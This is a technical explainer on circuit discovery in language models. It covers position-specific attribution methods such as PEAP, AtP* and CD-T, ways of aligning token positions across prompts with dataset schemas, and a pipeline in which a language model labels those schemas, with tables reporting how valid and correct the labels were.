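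Key edges can take the most computation to score. A simple program would recalculate a whole row of attention weights for every pair of positions, so the work would grow with the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues show how to score keys with work that grows only with the square, like ordinary attention. The algebra above suggests why this is possible, since the effect of a new key depends only on the old and new weight at one position and on quantities the model has already computed. The difference hardly matters on short prompts. With 1,000 tokens, even storing a score for each of the 249 million edges takes a lot of memory, and a researcher may want to group positions or restrict the search to certain heads.

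### AtP* and the limits of a linear estimate

PEAP recalculates the attention exactly but uses a gradient to approximate everything after the head's output. The score will be wrong if later layers don't respond in proportion to the size of a change. Kramár and colleagues studied this problem a year before PEAP, in their work on a method that scores components, rather than edges, at each token position.

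They started from Nanda's attribution patching (AtP), which multiplies the change in a component's value by the gradient at that value. In one set of experiments, the components were the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, and in another they were individual MLP neurons. Both sets had a separate copy of each component at each position, so Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron copies on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

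Kramár and colleagues compared AtP with real patching in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They found that AtP works well overall but misses some important components, and they identified two causes.

The first is saturation. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change in the key there has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. A large change can still move the attention elsewhere. Suppose key 1 in the worked example were 6 instead of 2. The weight on position 1 would be 0.995. Replacing the key with 0 would lower the weight to 0.333 and change the output by −1.32. But the gradient at the key is only about 0.01, so AtP would multiply it by the change of −6 and estimate an effect of −0.06. It would rank this key as unimportant although the key is responsible for most of the output.

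The correction recalculates the softmax with the new query or key and applies the gradient to the resulting attention weights. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes. It made the largest difference when Pythia-12B had to name the country that a city is in. Many of the components that AtP had missed in that experiment were queries and keys with a large shift in attention.

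PEAP's key formula follows the same principle. AtP*'s corrected score for a key sums its effects over all the positions that attend to it, while PEAP scores each of those effects separately. Summing PEAP's key scores over all t gives exactly the AtP* score, provided both use the same prompts and output measure. Query scores don't match this way, because AtP* replaces the query in all comparisons at once.

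However, PEAP corrects only the edges inside heads. A within-position edge into a key or query input is still scored with EAP, whose gradient passes through the softmax. With a key of 6, the key edge would correctly score −1.32, but an MLP that supplied the whole key would score only −0.06. The circuit could then include the key edge without the component that supplies the key. The averaged gradients that Hanna and colleagues introduced for EAP help with this kind of problem, and Kramár and colleagues discuss how to apply their own corrections to edges.

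The other cause is cancellation between different routes through the model, which is distinct from the cancellation between positions that affects pooled circuits. A component can make the correct answer more likely directly but less likely through its effect on a later layer. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the component looks ten times less important than it is.

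To reduce this risk, AtP* uses a procedure called GradDrop, which runs one extra backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect reveals the direct effect of 10. Such near-cancellations tend to depend on the particular prompt, so Kramár and colleagues found that GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts. They recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts. For attention components on a larger dataset, they suggest using only the softmax correction.

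The direction of patching also affects accuracy. Most experiments in the AtP* paper put counterfactual values into a clean run, as Haklay and colleagues do. When the researchers tested AtP* on IOI in the other direction, by restoring clean values in a counterfactual run, its rankings were noticeably worse, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Feldhus and colleagues work in this second direction, but with different models, tasks and output measure, so their scores may not have the same problem. As a precaution, they repeated the analysis on two models with another set of backward-pass rules and found the same main group of components.

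These scores are all safest to use as a filter. Kramár and colleagues rank the components by estimated effect and then patch the top ones, which reveals any that scored too high. Finding components that scored too low is harder, because testing all the rest one by one is impractical. Instead, they patch random subsets of the remaining components. By comparing the subsets that include a given component with those that don't, they estimate its effect and calculate an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the size of any missed effect.

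The same check should be possible for PEAP's edges. To test a value edge, for instance, a researcher can put the recalculated head output into a clean run and measure the actual change in the answer. This takes one forward pass. The check matters most for edges that a researcher plans to interpret individually. Haklay and colleagues judge the scores mainly by how faithful the resulting circuits are, and a circuit can be faithful even if some of its edge scores are poor estimates.

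### Splitting activations instead of taking gradients

Methods that don't use gradients can also score each position separately. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) follow one component's contribution forward through the model. Their method, CD-T, splits every activation into a relevant part, which comes from the chosen component, and an irrelevant part, which is everything else. At the start, the relevant part is usually the difference between the component's output and its average output over many prompts.

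Each layer then has a rule for splitting its output into a relevant and an irrelevant part. A matrix multiplication acts on the two parts separately. For an attention head, the method multiplies the relevant parts of the query and the key, then applies softmax to these products to get the relevant part of the attention weights. Multiplying this by the relevant part of the values gives the relevant part of the output. The rest of the true output counts as irrelevant, so the two parts always add up to the model's real activation. Hsu and colleagues describe the method as free of approximation.

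Which terms count as relevant is still a choice. In the worked example, suppose the chosen component supplies the whole value at position 1 and plays no part in the query or the keys. Removing it would lower the output by 0.787. Under CD-T's rules, the relevant parts of all three query-key comparisons are zero. Softmax turns three zeros into equal weights of one third, so the relevant part of the output is 0.333. The other 0.454 counts as irrelevant because it depends on both the component's value and attention from elsewhere. CD-T's parts add up exactly to the output, but the relevant part doesn't have to equal the effect of removing the component.

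CD-T searches backwards from the output. It finds the heads with the largest relevant share in the current targets, makes them the new targets and repeats, removing unnecessary heads. A node can be a whole head or a head at one position. The resulting circuit has no edges, and the relevance measure combines direct and indirect influence, so CD-T can report that a head matters at S2, but not whether it matters at END through a key or a value. For intermediate targets, the measure also ignores whether the influence is positive or negative.

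Hsu and colleagues compared the heads that CD-T selected with hand-built circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and the completion of Python documentation. CD-T separated heads inside those circuits from heads outside them with an average score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It was especially good at finding the negative and backup name movers, and it ran in seconds where ACDC often took hours. But these runtimes are for whole heads, not heads split by position. The search follows each candidate head forward individually, so splitting a 14-token prompt by position multiplies the number of candidates by 14.

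Treating positions separately helped in one of the three tasks, IOI, where the best circuit consisted of heads at specific positions and contained only 0.4% of the nodes. The best circuits for Greater-Than and the documentation task used whole heads. None of the searches included MLPs, which is a serious restriction if a researcher wants to know where a model processes information after moving it.

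### Graphs of features for a single prompt

Other methods replace heads and MLPs with learned features, which are patterns of activity that are often easier to interpret than a whole component. According to Haklay and colleagues, several of these methods had already distinguished between token positions, but only on prompts from a single template or on a few examples.

Researchers at Anthropic took this approach further in 2025 with attribution graphs. They train a replacement for the model's MLPs that represents the MLPs' computation with many features, only a few of which are active at once. The graph for a prompt has a node for each active feature at each token position, and nodes for the input tokens, the possible outputs and the replacement's errors. Each graph describes a single prompt, so researchers don't need to match positions between prompts. To make a general claim, they have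 to compare many graphs or test the same features on other prompts.

To calculate the edges, the researchers fix the attention weights and the scaling factors in the model's normalisation steps at the values they had on that prompt. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features at the same or earlier positions. This makes the edges easy to compute and removes the saturation problem, but the edges can't explain the attention weights. The original graphs have this limitation in common with the value-only formula. They can show information moving from "Mary" to the end of the prompt, but not why a head attended to "Mary", and a position that matters only by competing for attention gets no edge for that effect.

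Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the method to the attention weights. The comparison between a query and a key is a product, so they could split it into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. This is more specific than PEAP's key and query edges, which identify only a head and two positions. However, the split applies to the comparison before the softmax, so measuring how much a competing position changes the answer still requires a calculation like the one for key 2, or a direct intervention.

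## Aligning prompts of different lengths

A circuit found on one prompt may depend on details of that prompt, so researchers usually average scores over many prompts. Haklay and colleagues use 500 per task. Scores pooled across positions are easy to average because each edge has one score per prompt. If each edge has a separate score at each position, researchers must first decide which positions in different prompts count as the same.

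Two prompts in the style of the Greater-Than task show why the token's number is not enough:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War prompt | The | war | lasted | from | the | year | 17 | 41 | to | the | year | 17 | |
| Plague prompt | The | Black | Plague | lasted | from | the | year | 17 | 41 | to | the | year | 17 |

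The seventh token is the first two digits of a year in the war prompt and the word "year" in the plague prompt. Suppose an edge matters only at "41" and scores 0.6 there in both prompts. Averaging by token number gives it 0.3 at position 8 and 0.3 at position 9. If subjects of one, two, three, four and five tokens were equally common, it would get 0.12 at each of five positions. The edge could then drop out of the circuit even though it is equally important in every prompt. Averaging can weaken the scores of cross-position edges more, because the tokens at both ends have to match.

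### One fixed template

The simplest solution is to generate all prompts from one template and fill the gaps with words of equal token length. The real Greater-Than dataset is built this way, so it has no subjects like "Black Plague". Token 8 is always the last two digits of the first year, so the researcher can average the scores at each position.

A fixed template also lets researchers test a whole position and then leave it out. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces how Pythia-1B carries the number of a subject (singular or plural) to the position where it predicts the verb. The prompts are built like "the key near the cabinets", with "the" before each noun. The researchers intervened only on the relevant heads' attention between the prediction position and one earlier position at a time, and found that none of these heads used either "the". Attribution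 scores at the two positions were also small throughout training, so the final circuit leaves both positions out.

However, the result applies only to that template. In ordinary text, the fifth token has no particular role. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which builds circuits from learned features instead of whole components, therefore uses a different method for each kind of data. For prompts from a template, it treats the same feature at two positions as two nodes and averages each node's effect over the prompts. For free text, it sums each feature's effects over all positions and then averages over the examples, so the resulting circuit is position-pooled.

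### A few tokens with named roles

Prompts of different lengths can be compared at a few tokens that play the same role in each. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". The researchers added noise to the subject's embeddings, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored the model's original internal state at one layer and one token, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Because subjects differ in length, they averaged the results over 1,000 statements by role, such as the last token of the subject or of the prompt.

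The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last subject token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring an MLP's output brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The position of the last subject token varies between statements, so averaging by token number would have spread this effect over several positions.

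Averaging by role can still hide differences between prompts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the calculation with prompts about grammatical agreement and found a less stable pattern. Many individual prompts about facts didn't show a clear pattern either.

The five named roles of the hand-built IOI circuit work the same way whichever name comes first. But someone has to choose the roles before the search, and they cover only 5 of the 14 tokens in the example prompt. An automatic search restricted to these five can't discover a step at any of the other nine tokens. The busy node at "is" in the pronoun circuit of Conmy and colleagues shows that this is a real risk.

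### Counting from the end

Feldhus and colleagues number token positions backwards from the end of the prompt. Each of their prompts has some text to grade, then a fixed question such as "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?", then "Rating:". The last token is at position −1 in every prompt, and every word of the question has a fixed position too. This works for texts of any length and requires no labeling.

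Counting positions from the end gives stable roles only to the fixed ending. The text before the question can be anything, so position −30 may be a verb in one prompt and a comma in another. In the logical consistency task, each prompt has two free texts, a premise followed by a hypothesis. If the hypothesis has 8 tokens in one prompt and 12 in another, the whole premise shifts by four positions. If an edge carries information from a word in the premise to the word in the hypothesis that contradicts it, both ends would have different position numbers in almost every prompt, and the edge's score would be spread over many edges. Scores in the fixed ending would still add up as intended, so the ranking favours computation that happens after the model has read the text.

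The same problem affects the test of the circuit. Feldhus and colleagues restore each selected edge only at its own positions, so an edge selected at position −30 is active at −30 in every prompt, whatever word is there. The problem matters less when they compare circuits for different tasks, because they ignore positions and check only whether the same components are connected.

The clean and counterfactual prompts within each pair must also have the same number of tokens, because attribution subtracts one run from the other at each position. In the grammar task, the two prompts contain different sentences of equal length, so the same position might hold a noun in one and a preposition in the other. The difference between the runs then reflects this change as well as the difference in grammatical quality. Requiring equal lengths also reduces the data to 145 pairs for the grammar task and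 189 for the sentence similarity task.

Counting positions from the end can misalign tokens even a few places back. IOI prompts can end in "John gave a drink to" or "John said to". The second "John" has the same role in both, but it is at −5 in one and −3 in the other. This method works best for prompts with a long fixed ending and for questions about what happens in that ending.

### The dataset schema

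Haklay and colleagues wanted to keep the coverage of a fixed template without requiring equal lengths. Their dataset schema is an ordered list of labelled spans. To apply it to a prompt, someone assigns the tokens to the spans under these conditions:

- Every token belongs to exactly one span.
- The tokens of a span are consecutive.
- The spans come in the same order in every prompt, with none added or left out.

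A span may be empty in some prompts. Haklay and colleagues wrote schemas for their tasks by hand and also had a language model write schemas.

The handwritten schema for Greater-Than has 12 spans, one per word, with each year split into its first and last two digits. The subject span covers "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in the other. For IOI prompts with the correct name first, there are nine spans:

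| Span | Tokens in the example | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | When | 1 |
| IO | Mary | 2 |
| and | and | 3 |
| S1 | John | 4 |
| S1+1 | went | 5 |
| action1 | to the store, | 6–9 |
| S2 | John | 10 |
| action2 | gave a drink | 11–13 |
| to | to | 14 |

Each of the five named roles still has its own span, and the graph now also includes the tokens between those spans.

The next step is to build an abstract graph that all prompts in the dataset share. It has the same structure as the model's graph for a prompt with one token per span. For GPT-2 small with nine spans, the abstract graph has 311,859 edges, compared with 500,234 in the token-level graph of the 14-token example.

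For each prompt x, a function connects the abstract graph to the token-level graph. It takes an abstract edge from component u at span a to component v at span b and returns a set of edges:

f_x(u at a → v at b) = { u at i → v at j : token i is in span a, token j is in span b }

The set contains only edges that exist in the prompt's graph. A within-position edge stays at one token, so the set has n copies of it for a span of n tokens. A value, key or query edge from a span of m tokens to a later span of n tokens corresponds to m × n token-level edges. The abstract graph represents attention within a span of n tokens as an edge from the span to itself, which corresponds to n(n + 1)/2 token-level edges.

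The score of an abstract edge e is the sum over its token-level edges, averaged over the N prompts in the dataset:

score(e) = (1/N) × sum over x of [ sum over e′ in f_x(e) of score_x(e′) ]

The researcher computes the token-level scores on the real prompts, exactly as before, and only the averaging uses the schema. Selecting edges by these scores gives an abstract circuit C. To test it on a prompt, the researcher translates it back:

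circuit for x = all edges in f_x(e), for every e in C

For that prompt, the researcher keeps these token-level edges and ablates the rest. The same abstract circuit can therefore have different sizes in different prompts, and Haklay and colleagues report the average size.

### Two prompts worked through

With the usual Greater-Than counterfactual, within-position edges at the subject score zero. For a more informative example, suppose the counterfactual also replaces the subject with another of the same length. The table gives made-up scores for four abstract edges. Numbers joined by an arrow are the positions that a value edge connects.

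| Abstract edge | War prompt | Plague prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: MLP to later MLP, at the subject | at 2: 0.4 | at 2: 0.1; at 3: 0.5; sum 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B: value edge, subject to "lasted" | 2→3: 0.2 | 2→4: −0.1; 3→4: 0.5; sum 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C: value edge, subject to itself | 2→2: 0 | 2→2: 0; 2→3: 0.4; 3→3: 0; sum 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D: MLP to later MLP, at "41" | at 8: 0.6 | at 9: 0.6 | 0.6 |

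Edge D gets its full score of 0.6, although "41" is at different positions. The schema has solved the original problem.

Suppose the researcher keeps D, A and B, the three edges with the highest averages. This circuit has three token-level edges in the war prompt and five in the plague prompt, with two each for A and B and one for D. The five include the value edge from "Black" to "lasted", even though it scores only −0.1, because the abstract circuit has to keep or drop both halves of the subject together.

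Edge C is missing from the circuit because its average score is only 0.2. In the plague prompt, it scores 0.4 and carries information from "Black" to "Plague", perhaps to help the model recognise the two words as one name. The war prompt has no such step, which halves the average. A step that occurs only in longer subjects therefore has to be strong or common to get into the circuit. Empty spans also lower the average, since they add nothing to the sum but their prompts still count in N. If only a quarter of the prompts contain a word like "afterwards", edges at its span score a quarter of their average over those prompts.

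### What summing does inside a span

A schema pools scores across the positions within each span, just as a position-pooled circuit pools them across the whole prompt. If one span covered the whole prompt, each within-position edge would get its pooled EAP score, averaged over the prompts. If every token had its own span, the result would be the same as with a fixed template. Between these extremes, the choice of spans determines where scores are pooled, and both errors of pooling can recur within any span longer than one token.

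A long span can make weak edges look important. If an edge scores 0.1 at each of the four tokens in "to the store,", its total is 0.4, which ranks above an edge that scores 0.3 at the second "John". Edges between two long spans combine even more scores. One head's value edge from action1 to action2 combines 4 × 3 = 12 token-level edges, while its value edge from S2 to the final "to" has only one. Attention weights limit this effect on the sending side, because each receiving token's weights add up to one, however many tokens it attends to. The receiving side has no such limit, because each additional token adds another set of weights that sums to one.

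Dividing the sum by the number of token-level edges would remove the advantage of long spans, but it would also dilute the score of an edge that matters at only one token. An edge that scores 0.4 at one token of a four-token span and zero at the others would fall to 0.1. The sum is also better suited to deciding which edges to keep, because the circuit keeps or drops all copies of an edge in a span together.

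Scores inside a span can also cancel, for instance 0.5 at "Black" and −0.5 at "Plague". The formula then averages signed scores over prompts, so an edge that helps in half the prompts and hurts in the other half can end up with a score near zero. Aligning the tokens doesn't prevent this second kind of cancellation, which can also occur with a fixed template.

If the sum of absolute values in a span is much larger than the absolute value of the plain sum, it makes sense to split the span. The results of Meng and colleagues suggest a useful split for subjects, with one span for the last token and another for any earlier tokens. In the war prompt, the span for earlier tokens would be empty. The split would show whether an effect comes from "Black" or from "Plague", by which point the model has processed the whole name.

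Splitting a span also helps avoid false routes in the abstract graph. Suppose one edge into an MLP scores high at "Black", and an edge out of the same MLP scores high at "Plague". The abstract graph joins them at the subject span, so the route looks continuous. But an MLP works on one token at a time, so nothing passes from one edge to the other unless a head also moves information between the two words. Checking the token-level scores before interpreting a route through a long span can help catch this problem.

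### When the names change places

The IOI dataset has two types of prompt, named after the order of the names. In ABBA prompts, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the correct name comes first. In BABA prompts, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it comes second.

One schema can't cover both ABBA and BABA prompts. Information moves only forward, so an edge between "Mary" and the first "John" can only run from "Mary" to "John" in an ABBA prompt and from "John" to "Mary" in a BABA prompt. The token after the first "John" also changes, from "went" in ABBA to "and" in BABA. Haklay and colleagues therefore split the data, write two schemas and find a separate circuit for each. (The published BABA schema labels both "and" and "went" as S1+1, apparently by mistake.) They do the same for Winobias, where the right answer is the first person in some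 sentences and the second in others.

The alternative is a schema with one span for both names. Spans must be continuous, so this one would cover all of "Mary and John". Combining scores across that span is a bad choice for IOI. Suppose a name mover's value edge from "Mary" to the last token scores −2.0, because patching it removes the right answer, and its value edge from the first "John" scores 0.5, because patching it removes some support for the wrong answer. The combined edge scores −1.5. It still ranks high, but it no longer shows which name the head copies, which is the main thing a circuit for this task should explain.

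The rule about order is stricter than necessary for most of the circuit. In both types of prompt, edges run forwards from the first "John" to the second, from the second "John" to the end, and from "Mary" to the end. The only edges that change direction or disappear are among the names and the words between them. A looser schema could average the shared edges over all prompts and keep the others separate. Haklay and colleagues leave such relaxations to future work.

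The model may use different circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts even where the directions match. The simplest way to check is to trace each prompt separately.

### Tracing each prompt and grouping the results

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this with a method called ACC++. It needs one forward pass per prompt and no counterfactual prompt. Instead of estimating what would happen to the answer if an edge changed, it asks why each head attended where it did. The search starts with the components that directly affect the answer. For each head that attends strongly from one token to another, it proceeds as follows:

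1. Split the head's comparison between queries and keys into pairs of directions, using a standard matrix technique called singular value decomposition. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 pairs.
2. Measure what every earlier component contributes along each direction. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal, and the contributions of all candidates add up exactly to the comparison before the softmax.
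3. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight after the softmax. Remove them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. Add the removed signals to the circuit as edges, and repeat the process for the earlier heads that now belong to it.

For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head attended equally to all available tokens. At the 14th token, this is about 0.18. The average circuit in GPT-2 small has 85 nodes, each a component at a specific token, and 154 edges.

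Franco and colleagues built 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced the circuits for those the model answered correctly. They grouped these circuits by Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard similarity).

To compare circuits from different prompts, however, the analysis had to leave out positions. It covers 10,296 possible edges in GPT-2 small, or 658,944 when each direction counts separately, and records only whether a circuit contains each edge. The individual traces are position-specific, but the groups are based on lists that pool edges across positions. Checking whether the model uses an edge at the same place in two prompts still requires matching their tokens.

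The groups differed between models. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order (ABBA or BABA), and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups that mostly followed the wording. In Gemma-2 2B, they showed some tendency to split by name order, but several groups mixed both name orders and wordings. In mGPT, a multilingual model tested on English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts, the circuits split first by name order and then by language.

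For GPT-2 small, these results support the decision to use two schemas. Head 9.9, one of the name movers, appears in the typical circuit for both orders, but quite different signals direct its attention from the last token in each (their cosine similarity is negative). In BABA prompts, four earlier heads mark the correct name as the second item in a pair, and head 8.6 adds a matching signal at the last token. Head 9.9 then attends to the marked name. This can't work in ABBA prompts, where the correct name comes first. The signals there seem to reflect more general features of sentence structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, so they are less certain than the finding that the signals differ.

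In Pythia-160M, splitting the data by name order may not separate the prompts that the model processes differently. But the groups of prompts it processes differently can also reflect minor details. For example, two wordings differ mainly in whether people are "working at the store" or "commuting to the station". Their circuits are very similar, except that head 4.5 has an extra step at the last "to" in the "commuting to" prompt, possibly because "to" has already occurred. A single schema could probably cover both wordings, and the extra step would get a lower average score.

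Tracing prompts individually avoids having to choose an alignment before the search and keeps steps that occur in only a few prompts. However, ACC++ explains why heads attend to particular tokens, but when one of the signals comes from an MLP, it doesn't trace what caused the MLP to produce it. The copying experiments in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also showed that different circuits don't prove different mechanisms. That paper cites these prompt groups as a sign that some of the instability in circuit discovery follows the structure of the prompts. It would be useful here too to test each group's circuit on the other groups' prompts. If one group's circuit also works on another group's prompts, and the spans come in the same order, a shared schema is reasonable. If the circuit fails, averaging the two groups would produce a circuit that describes neither of them well.

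## Writing and applying a schema with a language model

Writing a schema by hand requires knowledge of the dataset and some idea of how the model processes it. Someone then has to label every prompt, and Haklay and colleagues use 1,000 per task, half to find the circuit and half to test it. They automated both the writing and the labeling with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Claude only divides the prompts into spans. The model under study is still GPT-2 small or Llama-3-8B, and PEAP computes the scores.

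### From fifteen prompts to a labelled dataset

The pipeline has five steps:

1. Draw three groups of five prompts and have Claude write a schema for each group. Claude sees no example schemas, so that they don't influence how it chooses the spans.
2. Give Claude all 15 prompts and the three candidate schemas, and ask for one merged schema.
3. Have Claude apply the merged schema to each of the 15 prompts. If the result breaks a rule, tell Claude what is wrong and let it try again. After three failed attempts, move on to the next prompt.
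4. Accept the schema if this works for at least 80% of the sample, which is 12 prompts. Otherwise, describe the problems to Claude and start again.
5. Have Claude label the whole dataset, one prompt at a time. Remove the prompts that still break a rule, and accept the run if at least 90% remain.

Haklay and colleagues include one of Claude's schemas for IOI. It has ten spans, which fit one of the sample prompts like this:

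| Span | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Initial Time Marker | Then, |
| First Person | Michael |
| Conjunction | and |
| Second Person | Matthew |
| Main Event | had a long argument |
| Punctuation | , |
| Time Transition | and afterwards |
| Active Person | Michael |
| Secondary Action | said |
| Final Preposition | to |

### Valid and correct labels

A labelling is valid if it meets the conditions for applying a schema (full coverage, consecutive tokens, the same spans in the same order), which a program can check. Its correctness is how closely it matches a labelling made by hand with the same schema. Haklay and colleagues score each prompt by the share of spans that have exactly the same tokens in both labellings, then average the scores over the prompts.

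In the example, if Claude puts both occurrences of "and" in the Conjunction span, the labelling is invalid because the two tokens aren't next to each other. If it puts the second "and" in the Punctuation span, the labelling is valid, but two of the ten spans differ from the table, so this one misplaced boundary lowers correctness to 80%. An average correctness of 88% could mean that three prompts in five have such an error.

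A labelling can be valid and correct even when the schema is poor. Claude applies another IOI schema from the same paper without any mistakes, but that schema puts both names in a single span, which makes an IOI circuit hard to interpret.

### Telling Claude what the studied model relies on

Claude chooses spans from the text alone, so it may combine tokens that the studied model treats differently. To reduce this risk, Haklay and colleagues add a saliency mask to each sample prompt, which marks the tokens that most affect the studied model's answer. They first calculate a score for each token:

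s(t) = ‖ embedding(t) · gradient of M at embedding(t) ‖

This method is called input times gradient. The score is high if scaling the token's embedding up or down a little would change the output measure M a lot. After a softmax over the scores, the mask marks every token with more than an equal share:

share(t) = exp(s(t)) / sum over i of exp(s(i))

mask(t) = 1 if share(t) > 1/n, otherwise 0

Here n is the number of tokens in the prompt. If four tokens have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, their shares are about 0.17, 0.17, 0.26 and 0.39, so the mask marks the last two. If all the scores were ten times as large, the last token would have a share of 0.98 and the mask would mark only that one. The mask therefore depends on the scale of the output measure. Greater-Than uses a difference in probabilities and IOI uses a difference in logits, so the same threshold may be stricter for one task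 than for the other.

Claude should give a token its own span if the mask marks the same role in many prompts. In all five IOI prompts that Haklay and colleagues print with their masks, each of the three names has a 1. The word "afterwards" has a 1 in three of the four prompts that contain it.

The final "to" has a 0 in all five, although 17 of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's hand-built circuit act there. The mask measures how much the word itself matters, and "to" gives little information about which name comes next. The position matters because of the information the heads move there. Haklay and colleagues therefore require a separate span for the last token of every prompt. But the model might use a token in the middle of the prompt in the same way, and neither the mask nor this rule would ensure that token gets its own span.

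Haklay and colleagues also tried two other ways of finding the important positions. One replaces each token's embedding in turn and measures the effect on the answer. The other estimates the effect of every component at every position, as in attribution patching, and adds up the estimates at each position. In principle, the second method can detect a position like the final "to". Both methods used average values from the Pile, a large collection of text, as replacements. The schemas were very similar to those from the gradient method, which the researchers preferred because it needs no replacement values.

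On Greater-Than, Claude separated the first two digits of the first year from the last two when it had the mask, as the handwritten schema does, but put all four in one span without it. The counterfactual prompt changes only the last two digits ("41"), so including within-position edges at the first two ("17") in the circuit has no effect. But when the schema has one span for the year, a circuit that includes a within-position edge at "41" must also include a copy of it at "17". These extra copies may partly explain why the circuits from the unmasked schema were less faithful at small sizes, but not why they were more faithful at larger sizes.

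### How often the pipeline worked

Haklay and colleagues ran the whole pipeline three times for each combination of model, dataset and method. The correctness figures are for the run reported in their main results.

| Studied model | Dataset | Mask | Valid in runs 1, 2 and 3 (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI, ABBA | no | 48.1, 92.4, 88.8 | 88.3 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI, ABBA | yes | 88.5, 98.7, 65.2 | 86.8 |
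| GPT-2 small | IOI, BABA | no | 87.2, 55.1, 98.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI, BABA | yes | 98.4, 87.5, 93.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-Than | no | 98.8, 100, 100 | 100 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-Than | yes | 100, 100, 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | IOI, ABBA | no | 99.9, 96.7, 99.8 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | IOI, ABBA | yes | 95.1, 88.1, 92.9 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | IOI, BABA | no | 96.1, 62.6, 77.9 | 81.5 |
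| Llama-3-8B | IOI, BABA | yes | 98.2, 96.9, 95.4 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Winobias, first person correct | no | 98.5, 96.0, 77.6 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Winobias, first person correct | yes | 96.5, 71.4, 95.3 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Winobias, second person correct | no | 76.6, 99.9, 93.5 | 97.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Winobias, second person correct | yes | 58.7, 98.2, 93.5 | 95.4 |

A third of the runs (14 of 42) fell below the 90% threshold. None of these were on Greater-Than, where every prompt has the same form. Every combination succeeded at least once in three attempts, but a researcher who runs the pipeline only once may well have to repeat it.

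The main results use the run with the highest validity. This choice is reasonable because it doesn't use the faithfulness of the circuits, but it makes the pipeline look more reliable than a single run is. One caption in the paper gives the first run instead, but that can't be right for the first row, where only 48.1% of the labellings were valid. The reported validity matches the best run in 11 of the 14 rows. Of the three exceptions, one is GPT-2 small on BABA prompts with a mask, where the reported validity is 93.7% although another run reached 98.4%. In the other two, 95.1% and 96.1% seem to have been swapped.

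High validity doesn't guarantee high correctness. For Llama-3-8B on BABA prompts without a mask, about 95% of the labellings were valid, but the correctness score was 81.5%. The mask made little difference to either measure overall. Six of the 21 runs with a mask failed, compared with eight of the 21 without, and average correctness was 94% with a mask and 92% without. This makes sense because the mask is meant to improve the choice of spans, while these figures measure how well Claude applied them.

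The other two language models Haklay and colleagues tried, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, produced too few valid labellings to meet the threshold. Both date from 2024, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this is weak evidence of what newer models can do.

### What the checks miss

Fifteen prompts are a small sample for a dataset with 15 templates. If the templates are equally common, each has a 36% chance of being absent from the sample, so on average about five are missing when Claude writes the schema. This may help explain how a schema can pass the trial in step 4 and still fail on half of the dataset.

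A schema could also pass the 90% threshold while failing on every prompt from one of the 15 templates, since each template makes up less than 7% of the prompts. The circuit would then describe only the other 14 templates, and the overall validity figure would not show this. Haklay and colleagues keep the comparison between methods fair by testing all circuits on the same prompts, those with valid labels in every run. This leaves about 90% of the data, which may not be representative of the full set.

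A researcher can detect such gaps by counting the removed prompts by type. The datasets in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) would suit this purpose. They include 32 variants of four tasks, and each variant changes one property of a basic version, such as the order of the names or active versus passive voice.

Valid but incorrect labels stay in the data, because finding them would require a person to check every prompt. Haklay and colleagues expect these errors to affect the faithfulness of the circuit. That is likely if the errors are inconsistent, because scores for the same role then end up in different spans. But if Claude always puts the second "and" in the Punctuation span, the circuit may still work well, because the researcher uses the same labels to average the scores and to translate the circuit back to each prompt. The error would then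 only matter if someone read the circuit and concluded that the model uses the comma.

Empty spans are another source of errors. A prompt without a word like "afterwards" should have an empty Time Transition span, but the program rejects labellings with empty spans until several attempts have failed. This rule is meant to stop Claude from leaving spans empty without good reason, but it could also lead Claude to fill the span with a neighbouring token, which the program would accept even though it is wrong.

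Faithfulness can be misleading as well. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same automatic method and found that the more faithful circuit sometimes did worse on held-out prompts. A small advantage in faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that one schema is better than another.

### When the language model already knows the answer

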